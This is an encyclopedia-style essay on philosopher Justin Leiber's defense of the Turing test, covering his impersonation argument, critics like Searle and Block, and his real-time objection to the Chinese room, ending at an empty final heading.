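# Justin Leiber's Defense of the Turing Test

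## What is the imitation game, and what did Leiber write about it?

Justin Leiber (1938–2016) was an American philosopher and novelist who defended the Turing test, the best-known proposal for deciding whether a machine can think. In the test, a machine exchanges typed messages with an interrogator who cannot see it, and tries to pass for a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game", and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what passing it would prove. In a book and several articles between 1989 and 2006, Leiber argued that critics had misread the test, and that its two most influential opponents, John Searle and Ned Block, had attacked it with imaginary machines that could not really pass it.

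### The game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* starts with a guessing game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, sits in another. The interrogator knows the two players only as X and Y, and must work out which is the man and which is the woman by asking them questions. Ideally they communicate by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't hear the players' voices. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks X about the length of his or her hair, and the man replies that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman and warn the interrogator not to believe the other player, but this doesn't help, because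 the man can say the same.

Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks, "Will the interrogator decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman? The standard is therefore how often the man deceives the interrogator. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman emphasize this point in *Turing Test*, their survey of the first fifty years of debate. They say the machine has to do as well as the man did, not beat the woman, and that the comparison is fair because neither the man nor the machine is what it pretends to be.

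Some pages later, Turing rewords the question. He asks whether one particular digital computer, given enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, could play A's role satisfactorily, "the part of B being taken by a man". The woman is no longer in the game, and Turing does not say whether the players' aims have changed. Saygin and colleagues assume that they have not, so that the machine and the man are both still imitating a woman. Most later writers have settled on a simpler version, now usually called the "Turing test", in which a machine and a human being face the interrogator and the machine tries to pass as the human being.

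Turing's sample questions fit the simpler version better, since none of them would help anyone tell a man from a woman. The interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying they never could write poetry. The player solves a chess problem in fifteen seconds with a mating move by the rook. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player answers 105621 after about half a minute, but the correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he explains later that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal it as a machine.

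Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would tell the players apart correctly at most 70 percent of the time. Blind guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the time limit as part of the forecast, and notes that anyone running the test can set them higher or lower. People often mistake these figures for the pass mark.

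### Why Turing changed the question

Turing meant the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he did not believe he could answer by defining its terms. If the meaning of "machine" and "think" lies in how people commonly use the words, then a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll should settle the question, and he calls that absurd. The question about the game is closely related to the old one and uses clearer words. He later calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Yet he does not abandon it entirely, since he grants that opinions will differ on whether the substitute is a proper one and spends much of the article answering people who say that machines cannot think.

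One advantage Turing saw in the game was that it separates intellectual from physical abilities. Artificial skin would not make a machine any more of a thinker, and a typed exchange keeps the interrogator from judging it by its looks. Conversation also lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. But Turing admits that the game may be unfair to the machine. A man who tried to pass for a machine would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in its own way yet fail to pass for a man. He calls this objection very strong and answers only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play well. Failing the game therefore shows little, and the argument has to rest on what follows from passing it.

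The most relevant part of Turing's article is his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answers that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same would hold for a man. This raises what philosophers call the problem of other minds, which is the question of what entitles anyone to believe that others think, given that only their behavior can be observed. If everyone insisted on certainty, A would believe that A thinks and B does not, while B would believe the reverse. "Instead of arguing continually over this point," Turing writes, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks."

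Turing thinks a machine would need more than fluent output to earn this courtesy. He compares the game with an oral examination, in which the examiner finds out whether a candidate understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks why a spring day would not do as well. The candidate replies that it would not scan, and that a winter's day would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubts that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as "an easy contrivance", and he expects most people who press the objection to abandon it rather than accept that they can be sure of no mind but their own. He grants that there is a mystery about consciousness but does not think anyone must solve it before answering the question about the game.

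### The reading that Leiber opposed

Turing's reply to Jefferson can be read in two ways. It may mean that good conversation is evidence of thought, the same sort of evidence that people have about one another. Or it may mean that thinking is nothing more than performing in this way. Many of Turing's readers have taken him in the second sense, and have given either a behaviorist or an operational definition of thinking. A behaviorist definition holds that to think is just to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways, whatever goes on inside. An operational definition fixes the use of a term by a procedure for deciding when it applies, as if "acid" simply meant "turns litmus paper red". On either definition, passing the test constitutes thinking rather than being evidence of it.

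The American philosopher Ned Block gave this reading its most careful statement in his 1981 article *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He begins with the operational form, which defines being intelligent as passing the test. ("Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.) This definition treats the test as infallible, so nobody could sensibly ask whether a machine that had passed was really intelligent, or whether one that had failed was intelligent but unlucky. Block therefore redefines intelligence as a disposition to pass. A machine may have this disposition and still fail on a given occasion, and a lucky pass does not prove that a machine has it.

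The definition still depends on the judges, who may be gullible, or may recognize an intelligent machine by its machine-like style and mark it down for that. Block therefore removes the judges and defines conversational intelligence as the disposition to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type, including things nobody ever types. Finally, he replaces "disposition" with "capacity", because an intelligent being may be paralyzed or may prefer not to seem intelligent.

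Block makes these repairs in order to refute the result, using the example of an imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies. He calls the position behaviorist and writes of Turing's own "behaviorist definition of intelligence", though he allows that Turing was willing to settle for a sufficient condition, on which anything that passes is intelligent but an intelligent thing may fail. The refined formula is Block's own. Turing wrote of an interrogator who guesses wrong, and in his account of the game he never defined thinking as a disposition to produce sensible replies.

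Many others shared Block's behaviorist reading of the test. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, calls this interpretation the canonical one and traces it back to at least 1952, when Wolfe Mays, a colleague of Turing's at Manchester, described Turing's criterion as behaviorist. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges was still writing of an operational definition in 2014. Proudfoot thinks they are all mistaken, partly because of how the game is designed. She argues that a behaviorist could test a machine by setting it a series of tasks, without using deception or a human contestant, and would have no reason to score the interrogator's mistakes instead of the machine's performance.

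The main rival reading comes from the philosopher James Moor, who holds that passing the test would be good inductive evidence of thought, understood as a matter of inner processes. Proudfoot rejects this reading too. She cites a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing agreed that the interrogator may not go behind the scenes and criticize the machine's method. That rule does little to undermine Moor's reading, since an examiner who never looks inside a candidate's head can still treat the answers as evidence of what goes on there. Moor's reading is harder to square with another remark from the broadcast, in which Turing said that once people can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they no longer regard it as thinking. Scholars still dispute what Turing took thinking to be, and Leiber is among those who reject the behaviorist definition.

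### Leiber's writings on Turing

Leiber was the son of the fantasy writer Fritz Leiber. He earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago, became a professor at the University of Houston in 1978 and ended his career at Florida State University. He wrote mostly about language, mind and cognitive science. His first novel, *Beyond Rejection* (1980), opens with an operation that puts one person's mind into another's body, and Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett included the description of the operation in their anthology *The Mind's I*.

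Leiber's writings on the test began with a reply to "A Simple Comment Regarding the Turing Test", which the psychologist Benny Shanon had published in the *Journal for the Theory of Social Behaviour*. The three-page reply, *Shanon on the Turing test* (Leiber, 1989), appeared in the same volume. Tracy Henley then argued against Shanon in "Chauvinism and Science" (1990), and Shanon responded a year later with "Chauvinism: A Misdirected Accusation".

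Leiber's book *An Invitation to Cognitive Science* followed in 1991, and its main characters are Turing and Ludwig Wittgenstein. In a long critical notice, *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, Proudfoot and Copeland praised its short explanation of why a test of thinking should involve impersonation. They also credited Leiber with drawing attention to a little-known 1948 report in which Turing anticipated connectionism, the study of computation by networks of simple, neuron-like units. They were much more critical of his argument that each person's mind must be equivalent to some Turing machine (Turing's abstract model of a computer, from 1936). They thought this conclusion follows only if some algorithm can calculate what the brain will do, and that whether one can is an empirical question.

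"The Light Bulb and the Turing-Tested Machine" appeared in 1992, in the journal that had published the reply to Shanon. Saygin and colleagues borrow its phrase "Chinese Turing Test Crib Book" for the rule book in Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese without knowing the language. Leiber (1995) returned to the subject in *On Turing's Turing test and why the matter matters*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. He demands there, as in the 1991 book and a 2006 article, that a machine offered as a counterexample be able to pass reliably and in real time.

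Leiber's last two pieces on Turing discuss the test alongside the rest of Turing's work. The earlier, "Turing and the Fragility and Insubstantiality of Evolutionary Explanations" (2001), begins with the test's separation of intellectual from physical abilities, which Leiber treats as a division between the cognitive and the natural sciences. Turing had suggested producing a machine that could pass the test by educating a "child machine", and he compared the experimenter's changes to its initial structure with genetic mutations. But in his work on morphogenesis, the process by which organisms take shape, he explained biology through physical and chemical causes alone, without appealing to purposes. Leiber agreed with this approach. He argued that evolutionary explanations are a kind of historical narrative, sometimes useful for guiding research but not part of biology as a natural science,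 and that they therefore cannot provide a foundation for psychology or the social sciences.

Leiber (2006), in *Turing's golden*, covered all of Turing's work, including the Turing machine, the proof that any formal language able to express arithmetic contains undecidable formulas, the Turing test, and his work in biology. He argued that these achievements "hang together" and had prospered in the fifty years since Turing's death.

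## What did Leiber think Turing meant the game to show?

Turing opened his article on machine thinking with a game in which a man tries to pass as a woman, and it is hard to see how the game bears on whether machines can think. A man who fools the interrogator does not become a woman, so the test cannot rest on a general rule that talking exactly like a member of a group makes someone a member of it. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges concluded that the opening was a "red herring" and that Turing had muddled his own proposal by including it.

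Proudfoot and Copeland find another defense of the test implausible as a reading of Turing. On this defense, a machine that passes counts as a thinker because it displays particular abilities, such as arguing well, replying quickly and handling language. They object that an examiner could check for those abilities directly. Pretending to be someone else would be a clumsy way to display them, and the game with the man and the woman would be irrelevant. Yet Turing keeps returning to imitation and deception.

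### The impersonation argument

Leiber's own answer takes up little space in *An Invitation to Cognitive Science*, but it gives the opening game a purpose. He suggested that a man who passes as a woman can do so only because he has managed to think like one. Proudfoot and Copeland draw out the argument behind this suggestion, which runs as follows:

1. Anyone or anything that successfully impersonates another's conversation must be able to think like that other.
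2. A machine that passes the Turing test successfully impersonates a human being's conversation.
3. Therefore a machine that passes must be able to think like a human being, and so must be able to think.

The man's success does not make him a woman, because his answers depend on how he can think and reveal nothing else about him. A machine that passes would not be human either, but the argument only has to show that it can think.

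The first premise is the weak point. The man in Turing's game could already remember, reason and imagine before he started playing, and he uses these abilities to work out what a woman would say about her hair. His success shows how much a thinker can do with these abilities, but not that something without them could never produce the same answers. Leiber therefore needs another reason to believe that only a thinker can keep up such a conversation.

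Descartes had proposed a conversational test in 1637. He held that no machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do", because this takes reason, which can deal with any situation, and a mechanism has only fixed responses. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, credits Leiber's 1991 book with noticing that this test anticipates Turing's. Descartes used it to rule out machines and animals, whereas Turing thought that a machine might one day pass and that failure would prove little. Both men took open-ended conversation to be a sign of some underlying ability.

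In Leiber's argument, passing the test is evidence of thinking, not its definition, just as a fingerprint on a glass is evidence that somebody held it but is not the holding itself. The first premise treats thinking as what explains the conversation. Under a behaviorist definition, the conversation would already be the thinking, so there would be nothing left to explain. Leiber's version allows someone to say, without contradiction, that a machine passed the test but wasn't really thinking.

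James Moor's inductive reading, published in 1976, has the same structure but makes a weaker claim. Saygin and colleagues report his two reasons for trusting the test: conversation gives an interrogator direct or indirect access to nearly every activity that counts as evidence of thinking, and the test is demanding, since skill at one task is not enough to pass. Moor accepted that later evidence might overturn the verdict. A single machine that passed without thinking would therefore do little damage to his position, because a reliable test can occasionally be wrong, but it would do more to Leiber's, whose first premise is that an impersonator *must* be able to think.

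Douglas Stalker objected to Moor that a computer's success is better explained by its physical structure, program and surroundings alone than by a mind. Moor replied that the two explanations are compatible, since we can describe the same performance as millions of changes in circuit states or, more simply, as the work of a mind. Leiber can use this reply too, but it only shows that the mental explanation is permissible. Stalker was asking why anyone should prefer it for a machine. Moor answered that it is simpler and easier to understand, which might satisfy someone who merely found it convenient to talk as if the machine had a mind.

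Proudfoot and Copeland thought Leiber's suggestion was the only reading that fits Turing's text. They added that critics who attack only behaviorism therefore fail to address the test. But they also saw that the impersonation argument resembles the argument from analogy, which Leiber had overlooked. Philosophers have long used that argument to defend belief in other minds. It says that other people behave as I do, and my behavior comes from thoughts and feelings, so theirs probably does too. The impersonation argument also infers a mental cause from behavior. Leiber had presented cognitive science as a replacement for the old picture of the mind as a soul inside a body, but on his account the field's best-known test relies on that picture's standard argument.

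One well-known fault of the argument from analogy, as Hauser points out, is that it generalizes from a single case, one's own. That is a poor basis for people's confidence that others have minds. Moor's version is less open to this objection because he treats the belief that other people think as part of a theory that explains their behavior, and the behavior of many people can support a theory. Leiber's premise would be easier to defend in that form.

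### ELIZA and PARRY

The first premise holds only if conversation is special, because many other performances are easy to fake. Keith Gunderson made this point in 1964 with a game in which the interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and guesses, from the way someone steps on it, whether a man or a woman is on the other side. Gunderson then replaced the man with a box that drops a rock whenever an electric eye detects a foot. The box might fool the interrogator as often as the man did, but nobody would say it was imitating anyone. John Stevenson replied in 1976 that the imitation game is different because a machine that played it well would have an impressive range of abilities.

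Two early programs suggest that conversation can also be easy to fake, and Proudfoot and Copeland name both as possible counterexamples to the impersonation principle. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, is best known for playing a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords in what the user typed and turned many statements back into questions, which is roughly what people expect of a certain kind of therapist. PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues described in 1971, played a patient with paranoia. It kept measures of fear, anger and mistrust that changed during the conversation and affected its replies. It relied mainly on keywords and did not parse sentences or work out which sense of a word the speaker intended.

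Saygin and colleagues describe a formal trial in which PARRY did well. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed two patients by teletype, one a person and the other the program, without knowing that a computer might be involved. Another 33 psychiatrists read the transcripts. Colby's team first asked both groups to rate how paranoid the patients were, and afterwards to say which was the program. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at identifying the program. When the team sent pairs of transcripts to another sample of psychiatrists, 48 percent identified it correctly.

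PARRY refutes the first premise, if the premise is taken literally. The program imitated a patient's conversation well enough to deceive specialists, and hardly anyone would say that a keyword program could think like the patient. But the test was much easier than Turing's. The interviewers were assessing an illness and had no reason to look for a machine. The psychiatrists who received the transcripts knew that one of each pair came from a program, but they could not ask it anything. And since people expect a paranoid patient to be evasive and irrational, an irrelevant answer could pass for a symptom. Saygin and colleagues note that this would not excuse irrelevant answers from a program imitating people in general.

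Leiber can keep the premise if "successfully" means holding up under open-ended questions from someone who is trying to find the impostor. This amendment is reasonable, since Turing's interrogator is doing that, and Leiber's later demand that a counterexample pass reliably and in real time similarly raises the standard for passing. But the argument then depends on how hard the questioning is, and a short or friendly conversation would support the conclusion very little.

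### The exchange with Shanon

In his 1989 paper, Benny Shanon objected to the typed messages themselves. He argued that the test admits only the kinds of human behavior that a computer's structures and operations can carry out, and so assumes that cognition is independent of social life, feeling, motivation and control of the body. He concluded that the only remaining way to tell people from machines is to "look at them, touch them, tickle them" and perhaps see whether you fall in love with them.

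Leiber replied that Shanon seemed unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals. Turing had called this the "heads in the sand" objection, the feeling that thinking machines would be so dreadful that it is better to believe them impossible. He thought it called for consolation more than refutation. Leiber's reply is weak because it concerns Shanon's motives, and someone who was happy for machines to think could still doubt that a typed conversation would show that they did.

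The rest of Leiber's reply is better. According to Saygin and colleagues, he denied that Turing assumes a theory of the mind as a symbol processor, and said that the 1950 article contains ample evidence to the contrary. Turing does allow for a machine whose builders developed it by experiment and cannot explain how it works. He goes on to consider only digital computers, which do process symbols, but this limits only which machines he discusses. The interrogator would judge a machine built on some other principle in the same way.

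Leiber also denied that Turing assumes thinking to be independent of the body and the emotions. An argument Hauser makes against the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad helps to show why Leiber could be right. Harnad had proposed a "Total Turing Test", in which a robot must do everything that people can do in the physical world, and he suspected that the ability to use language depends on the ability to sense and move. Hauser answers that if Harnad's suspicion is correct, the typed test is already enough, because anything that could converse would have to have the bodily abilities too. If it is wrong, testing for bodily abilities is no way to find out about language. Similarly, if nothing can think or talk like a person without feelings, a machine that lacks them should sooner or later say something wrong.

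Typed questions can also cover more of bodily and social life than Shanon allowed. Robert French proposed in 1990 that interrogators ask players to rate invented words, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal. Most English speakers would find the name unappetizing because it sounds like "ugly", "blob" and "bog", and they have picked up such associations over a lifetime without trying. French expected questions like this to expose any machine that had not lived as a human being. Even if he was wrong about that, they would take the conversation beyond abstract subjects.

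Shanon could still say that a machine might learn to talk about being tickled without ever feeling it. If so, Leiber could not infer the feeling from the talk. His argument would still support a conclusion about thinking, unless Shanon could show that thinking requires the feeling.

### Judging other people

Leiber went further than Turing about other minds. Turing had said that people politely assume that everyone thinks. Proudfoot and Copeland report that in the 1991 book Leiber based this assumption on the Turing test, claiming that I have to use the test to decide whether any other human being thinks. If so, it would be unfair to reject a kind of evidence for machines that everybody accepts for people.

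He had argued for something similar in *Can Animals and Machines Be Persons?*, a philosophical dialogue from 1985. Hauser quotes a line from it: "We can't write solipsism species-wide." A solipsist, in this sense, can be sure of no mind but their own. Leiber argued that humans cannot claim a special, intimate knowledge that all humans think and then ask computers, chimpanzees or visitors from space for additional proof, which might be impossible to give.

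Hauser uses this against a defense of John Searle based on the idea that we may believe other people have minds because they have brains like ours. Each person knows only one mind from the inside. Even if I could tell that my brain is necessary for my thoughts, I would not know that having a brain is enough for somebody else to have thoughts. Belonging to the same species does not give me access to another person's mind, so I still have to rely on what people say and do.

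However, the parity claim as Proudfoot and Copeland report it is too strong. People credit dogs and small children with wants and perceptions, although neither could pass for an adult in a typed conversation. In Hauser's view, everyday judgments rest on "partial Turing Tests", which test for the ability in question and require much less than the full test. He thinks passing the full test would be strong evidence of thought, but he does not think passing is necessary. This weaker position is fair enough for Leiber's purposes, since conversation still counts as evidence in both cases.

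Paul Schweizer raised a harder problem in 1998. When we talk to a stranger, we already know a great deal about human beings. They have a long record of inventing languages and games such as chess, and a few sentences from one of them are convincing partly because of that record. A new type of machine has no such record, so the same conversation might be good evidence about a person and poor evidence about a machine. Schweizer is surely right that background knowledge matters, but the human record is itself a record of behavior. It is a reason to ask for more behavior from machines before trusting a short test, not for a different kind of proof.

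Ludwig Wittgenstein would have rejected the comparison, which is awkward for Leiber because he claimed Wittgenstein as a forerunner of cognitive science. On Proudfoot and Copeland's interpretation, Wittgenstein held that the belief that other human beings have minds needs no justification. It is built into the way we use words like "think", and machines do not resemble us in the ways that would let us extend those words to them. If he was right, people do not apply even a lenient test to one another.

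### Did Leiber take the test as an operational definition?

Saygin and colleagues say that Leiber's 1995 paper "views the TT as an operational definition", which seems to contradict his 1991 reading. If "thinking" simply means passing the test, we do not infer a mental cause from the conversation. Leiber might have changed his mind after 1991, but the passages that Saygin and colleagues quote from the 1995 paper do not suggest that he did.

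In one of these, Leiber says that a critic needs to describe a machine that could pass in real time "but which somehow is not really thinking". Under a strict operational definition, this request would make no sense, because any machine that passed would count as thinking. Leiber asks for a realistic example, which suggests that he thought such a machine was possible but that critics had failed to describe one. The other passage, with its claim that "our problem [is] one of engineering", fits either reading.

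Saygin and colleagues probably use the term loosely. Later in their survey they ask whether the test is an operational definition as opposed to a "philosophical criterion", which a critic may attack with machines that nobody could build. They seem to mean a test that somebody could actually run, and Leiber did insist on treating Turing's test that way. Such a test can provide evidence without defining anything, as a blood test does, so their description of Leiber is compatible with the impersonation argument, although the label is misleading.

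Turing had little interest in definitions. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot cites his 1952 radio remark that, if he had to define thinking, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He did not see why people needed to agree on a definition. This is good evidence against the operational reading of Turing, whatever Leiber thought of that reading in 1995.

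### Other explanations of the game

Saygin and colleagues solve the puzzle about the woman by arguing that she makes the comparison fair, since she provides a neutral standard for judging the two impostors. They think this is why Turing did not choose a simpler game with one interrogator and one hidden player, where there would be nothing to compare. In their view, a woman imitating a man would have worked as well. Judith Genova, by contrast, argued in 1994 that Turing chose the sexes deliberately and wanted to question whether gender is a natural category.

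The fairness explanation accounts for the arrangement of the players at least as well as Leiber's does. It explains how to score the machine but gives no reason to think that a machine with a good score is thinking. A contest in stepping on toes could be just as fair, and a good score in it wouldn't show thinking either. Leiber's argument is meant to supply the missing reason. One can accept both explanations, with the man's score as the standard and the impersonation principle as the reason to care whether a machine reaches it.

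Proudfoot's later reading does conflict with Leiber's. She and Copeland had endorsed the view that Turing is best read as inferring thought from conversation, but she came to reject it after giving more weight to Turing's 1948 report. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing says that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends on "our own state of mind and training" no less than on what the thing itself is like. One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behavior, would not. Turing then describes an early form of the imitation game, in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a person following a chess program with pencil and paper, and may find it hard to tell which. He had tried a version of this game.

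Proudfoot concludes that Turing took intelligence to be somewhat like color. On one philosophical account, a thing is red just in case it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in a game where any subject may come up. *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (Proudfoot, 2022) adds that the game has to take place in the actual world, which excludes machines that are only logically possible. On this view, appearing intelligent is sufficient but not necessary, because an intelligent machine might still fail. She finds the same pattern in Turing's remarks on free will, where he is inclined to say that a machine has originated something if it surprises its teacher in an interesting way.

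If Proudfoot is right, Leiber has misidentified what the game is for. She argues that there would be no observer-independent fact about the machine's intelligence for the conversation to be evidence of. Her reading, unlike Leiber's, also explains why Turing scores the interrogator's mistakes and why he insists on an interrogator who is not an expert on machines, even though an expert would be better at gathering evidence.

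But the 1948 passage is less decisive than Proudfoot makes it. Turing is describing when we *regard* something as intelligent, and that might depend on our state of mind even if being intelligent does not. Proudfoot considers this possibility and replies that it would be too ordinary a point for Turing to stress, since every judgment depends partly on the judge. But Turing may have had a particular bias in mind, the tendency to stop seeing intelligence in anything once we know how it works, and that would have been worth stressing to readers who were sure that machines could not think. He also gives the properties of the object as much weight as the state of the observer, and in the oral examination to which he compared the game in 1950, the examiner is trying to find out something about the candidate, so Turing's text is closer to Leiber on this point.

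## How did Leiber answer Searle's Chinese room?

Leiber's impersonation argument fails if something that does not think can hold a conversation under close questioning. John Searle's Chinese room is supposed to be an example.

### Searle's argument

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them too. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example in discussing strong AI was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Because the program stored general information about restaurants, it could work out that the man didn't eat the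 hamburger, which the story doesn't say.

Searle asks what it would be like to do the computer's work himself:

1. He knows no Chinese. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English, which tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back.
2. Without his knowing it, the batches contain background information, a story and some questions. The symbols he hands back are answers, and the rules are the program.
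3. In time his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker.
4. He still understands no Chinese. If someone gives him a story in English, he understands it, because he knows what the words mean.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle meant this to count against the Turing test as well. His answers in Chinese and in English would both satisfy an interrogator, but he would understand only the English ones. He later restated the argument as a set of premises and a conclusion, in a version that Dennett (1987) quotes and attacks in *Fast Thinking*. The premises are that programs consist of purely formal rules (syntax), that syntax is not enough for meaning (semantics), and that minds have meaningful contents. Searle concludes that no program is enough by itself for a mind. In this version,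 he uses the room only as a reminder that syntax is not enough for meaning.

### The real-time requirement

Leiber's objection applies to the third step, where Searle goes from a program about restaurants to flawless Chinese in a single sentence. Searle supposes that he becomes very good at following the rules and that the programmers become very good at writing them. This does not give the "reasonably detailed description" that Leiber demanded, which was of a machine that passes in real time without thinking. Saygin and colleagues report that Leiber thought the test unrefuted partly because of practical matters of memory, reliability and speed.

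Turing's forecast was for computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits. At eight digits per printed character and 2,500 characters per page, that would fill about 50,000 pages. The man in the room would have to repeatedly find the right line in those pages while keeping written notes on the conversation so far.

Speed is a bigger problem. Suppose, to use an example that isn't Leiber's, that a processor carries out a billion steps in one second to produce a reply. A clerk following the same program by hand at one step a second would need about 32 years, without sleep, to produce the same reply, but the interrogator in Turing's forecast has only five minutes.

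The clerk also has to be reliable. If he makes one mistake per million steps, he will make about a thousand before he finishes the first reply. Some may do no harm, but a single wrong symbol early on can spoil everything that depends on it.

A man working by hand could not pass the test, then, so he is not an example of something that passes without understanding.

### Does speed matter to understanding?

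Searle can answer that the man never needed to pass the Turing test. A fast computer could do that, and the man would show what the program contributes. If shuffling meaningless symbols gives him no understanding at one step a second, it is hard to see why a billion steps a second should give a computer any. If speed did turn out to be necessary for understanding, Searle could welcome that result, because it would mean the program is not enough by itself. He replied similarly to the suggestion that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, writing that this already concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols.

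This is a good defense of Searle's claim about programs. But the Turing test applies to working machines, and Leiber can defend the test without holding that a program is enough for thought regardless of what runs it or how fast. He can agree that the clerk understands nothing and ask how Searle knows that the fast computer understands nothing either.

Searle's critics had already questioned this step. According to what he calls the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) argued that this doesn't settle the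 matter. He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process carried out in the man's head Dr. Jekyll, after the characters in Stevenson's novel. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll might, if the process meets the other conditions for understanding.

Searle says that this reply begs the question, because its only ground for believing that a second mind is present is that the answers are good. He is right that good answers can't settle the matter when their value as evidence is in dispute. But he also needs a reason to think that whatever is true of the man is true of the process, and most of the support for that comes from readers' intuitions about the example. Readers can easily imagine a man with a rule book and a few slips of paper, but will struggle to imagine 50,000 pages of rules and a billion steps for each reply. Searle's other examples have the same fault. In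 one, the man opens and closes valves in water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, but a reader probably pictures only a few dozen pipes. Readers may therefore feel certain that nothing in the system understands because they are imagining a much smaller system. This is a reason to distrust their intuition, but it doesn't show that the large system understands.

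Dennett gives speed a more important role. He calls it "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense. He compares two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other and made of beer cans tied with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. He says we may therefore call the fast machine a mind and refuse to call the slow one that. He doesn't believe a mind suddenly appears at some critical speed. If the outside world slowed down by the same factor, the slow machine would manage equally well.

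Dennett's argument is more convincing about guiding a body than about conversation. If someone took 32 years to give an apt answer to a letter, the delay alone would be no reason to say they hadn't understood it. Leiber needs only the weaker claim that a machine must be fast to pass the Turing test.

Dennett's argument didn't persuade Searle, who told him in correspondence that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", and wrote that a robot could get about successfully and still be a "total zombie", with no mental states. Searle also granted that a device made of silicon chips might reproduce everything a human brain does, in real time. But Leiber wanted a machine that passes the test and clearly doesn't think, and neither of Searle's examples is one. The clerk clearly doesn't understand Chinese, but he couldn't pass the test. The silicon device could pass, but it might understand,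 since Searle says that whether silicon can produce a mind is an empirical question. Dennett complains that Searle never explains how anyone could investigate it.

Searle comes closest to Leiber when he discusses a robot whose behavior is indistinguishable from a human's. He agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that such a robot had a mind if we knew nothing more about it. He would give up that belief if he learned that a man inside was following rules for symbols the man didn't understand. But no man could work fast enough to run the robot, so nobody will ever discover this. We might instead discover that the robot runs a program, and Searle would give up the belief then too. That discovery would justify giving it up only if he had already shown that a robot running a program cannot understand, and the clerk's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show this.

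Leiber's demand is therefore enough for his defense of the test. Searle still has his second premise, that syntax is not enough for meaning, but he now needs to support it with something other than the room. Dennett rejects the premise. He agrees that a program lying on a shelf means nothing, but thinks the right program running on a fast enough machine has the only kind of meaning there is. He later complained, in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, that Searle had never answered the essay. Leiber's point about real time does not commit him to Dennett's view of meaning, but it doesn't refute the premise either. Someone who accepts the premise on other grounds can still deny that a machine that passes the test is thinking.

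### "One of engineering"

Leiber's remark that "our problem [is] one of engineering" resembles one of Turing's, but Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming and that the necessary advances in engineering would probably come.

Leiber's remark is sensible if it means that philosophers cannot tell by reasoning alone which designs would pass. Saygin and colleagues compare Leiber's attitude with that of Harnad, who advised anyone making claims about what a model can do to "first get it to run". They add that the test's defenders should likewise be able to propose a more or less realizable way of passing. In 1995, long before large language models, the defenders could not describe such a machine either.

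Engineers might also have found that no electronic computer was fast enough. Dennett took this possibility seriously. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which would take the clerk about 32 million years. Supercomputers have since passed that rate, but Dennett thought the true figure might be much higher if molecules inside each neuron also process information, an idea he called speculative. In 1987 he was ready to bet that anything as clever in real time as the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO would have an organic brain controlling it. But he thought that failing to build a fast enough computer would be only an engineering failure and would not undermine a computational theory of the mind.

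Leiber's remark is wrong if it means that building the machine would leave nothing to discuss. Searle asks about a machine that already works, so making the machine faster or more reliable would not answer his question. An engineer can show that a machine passes the Turing test, but we need arguments, such as Leiber's own about impersonation, to decide whether passing is good evidence of thought.

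### The Church-Turing thesis

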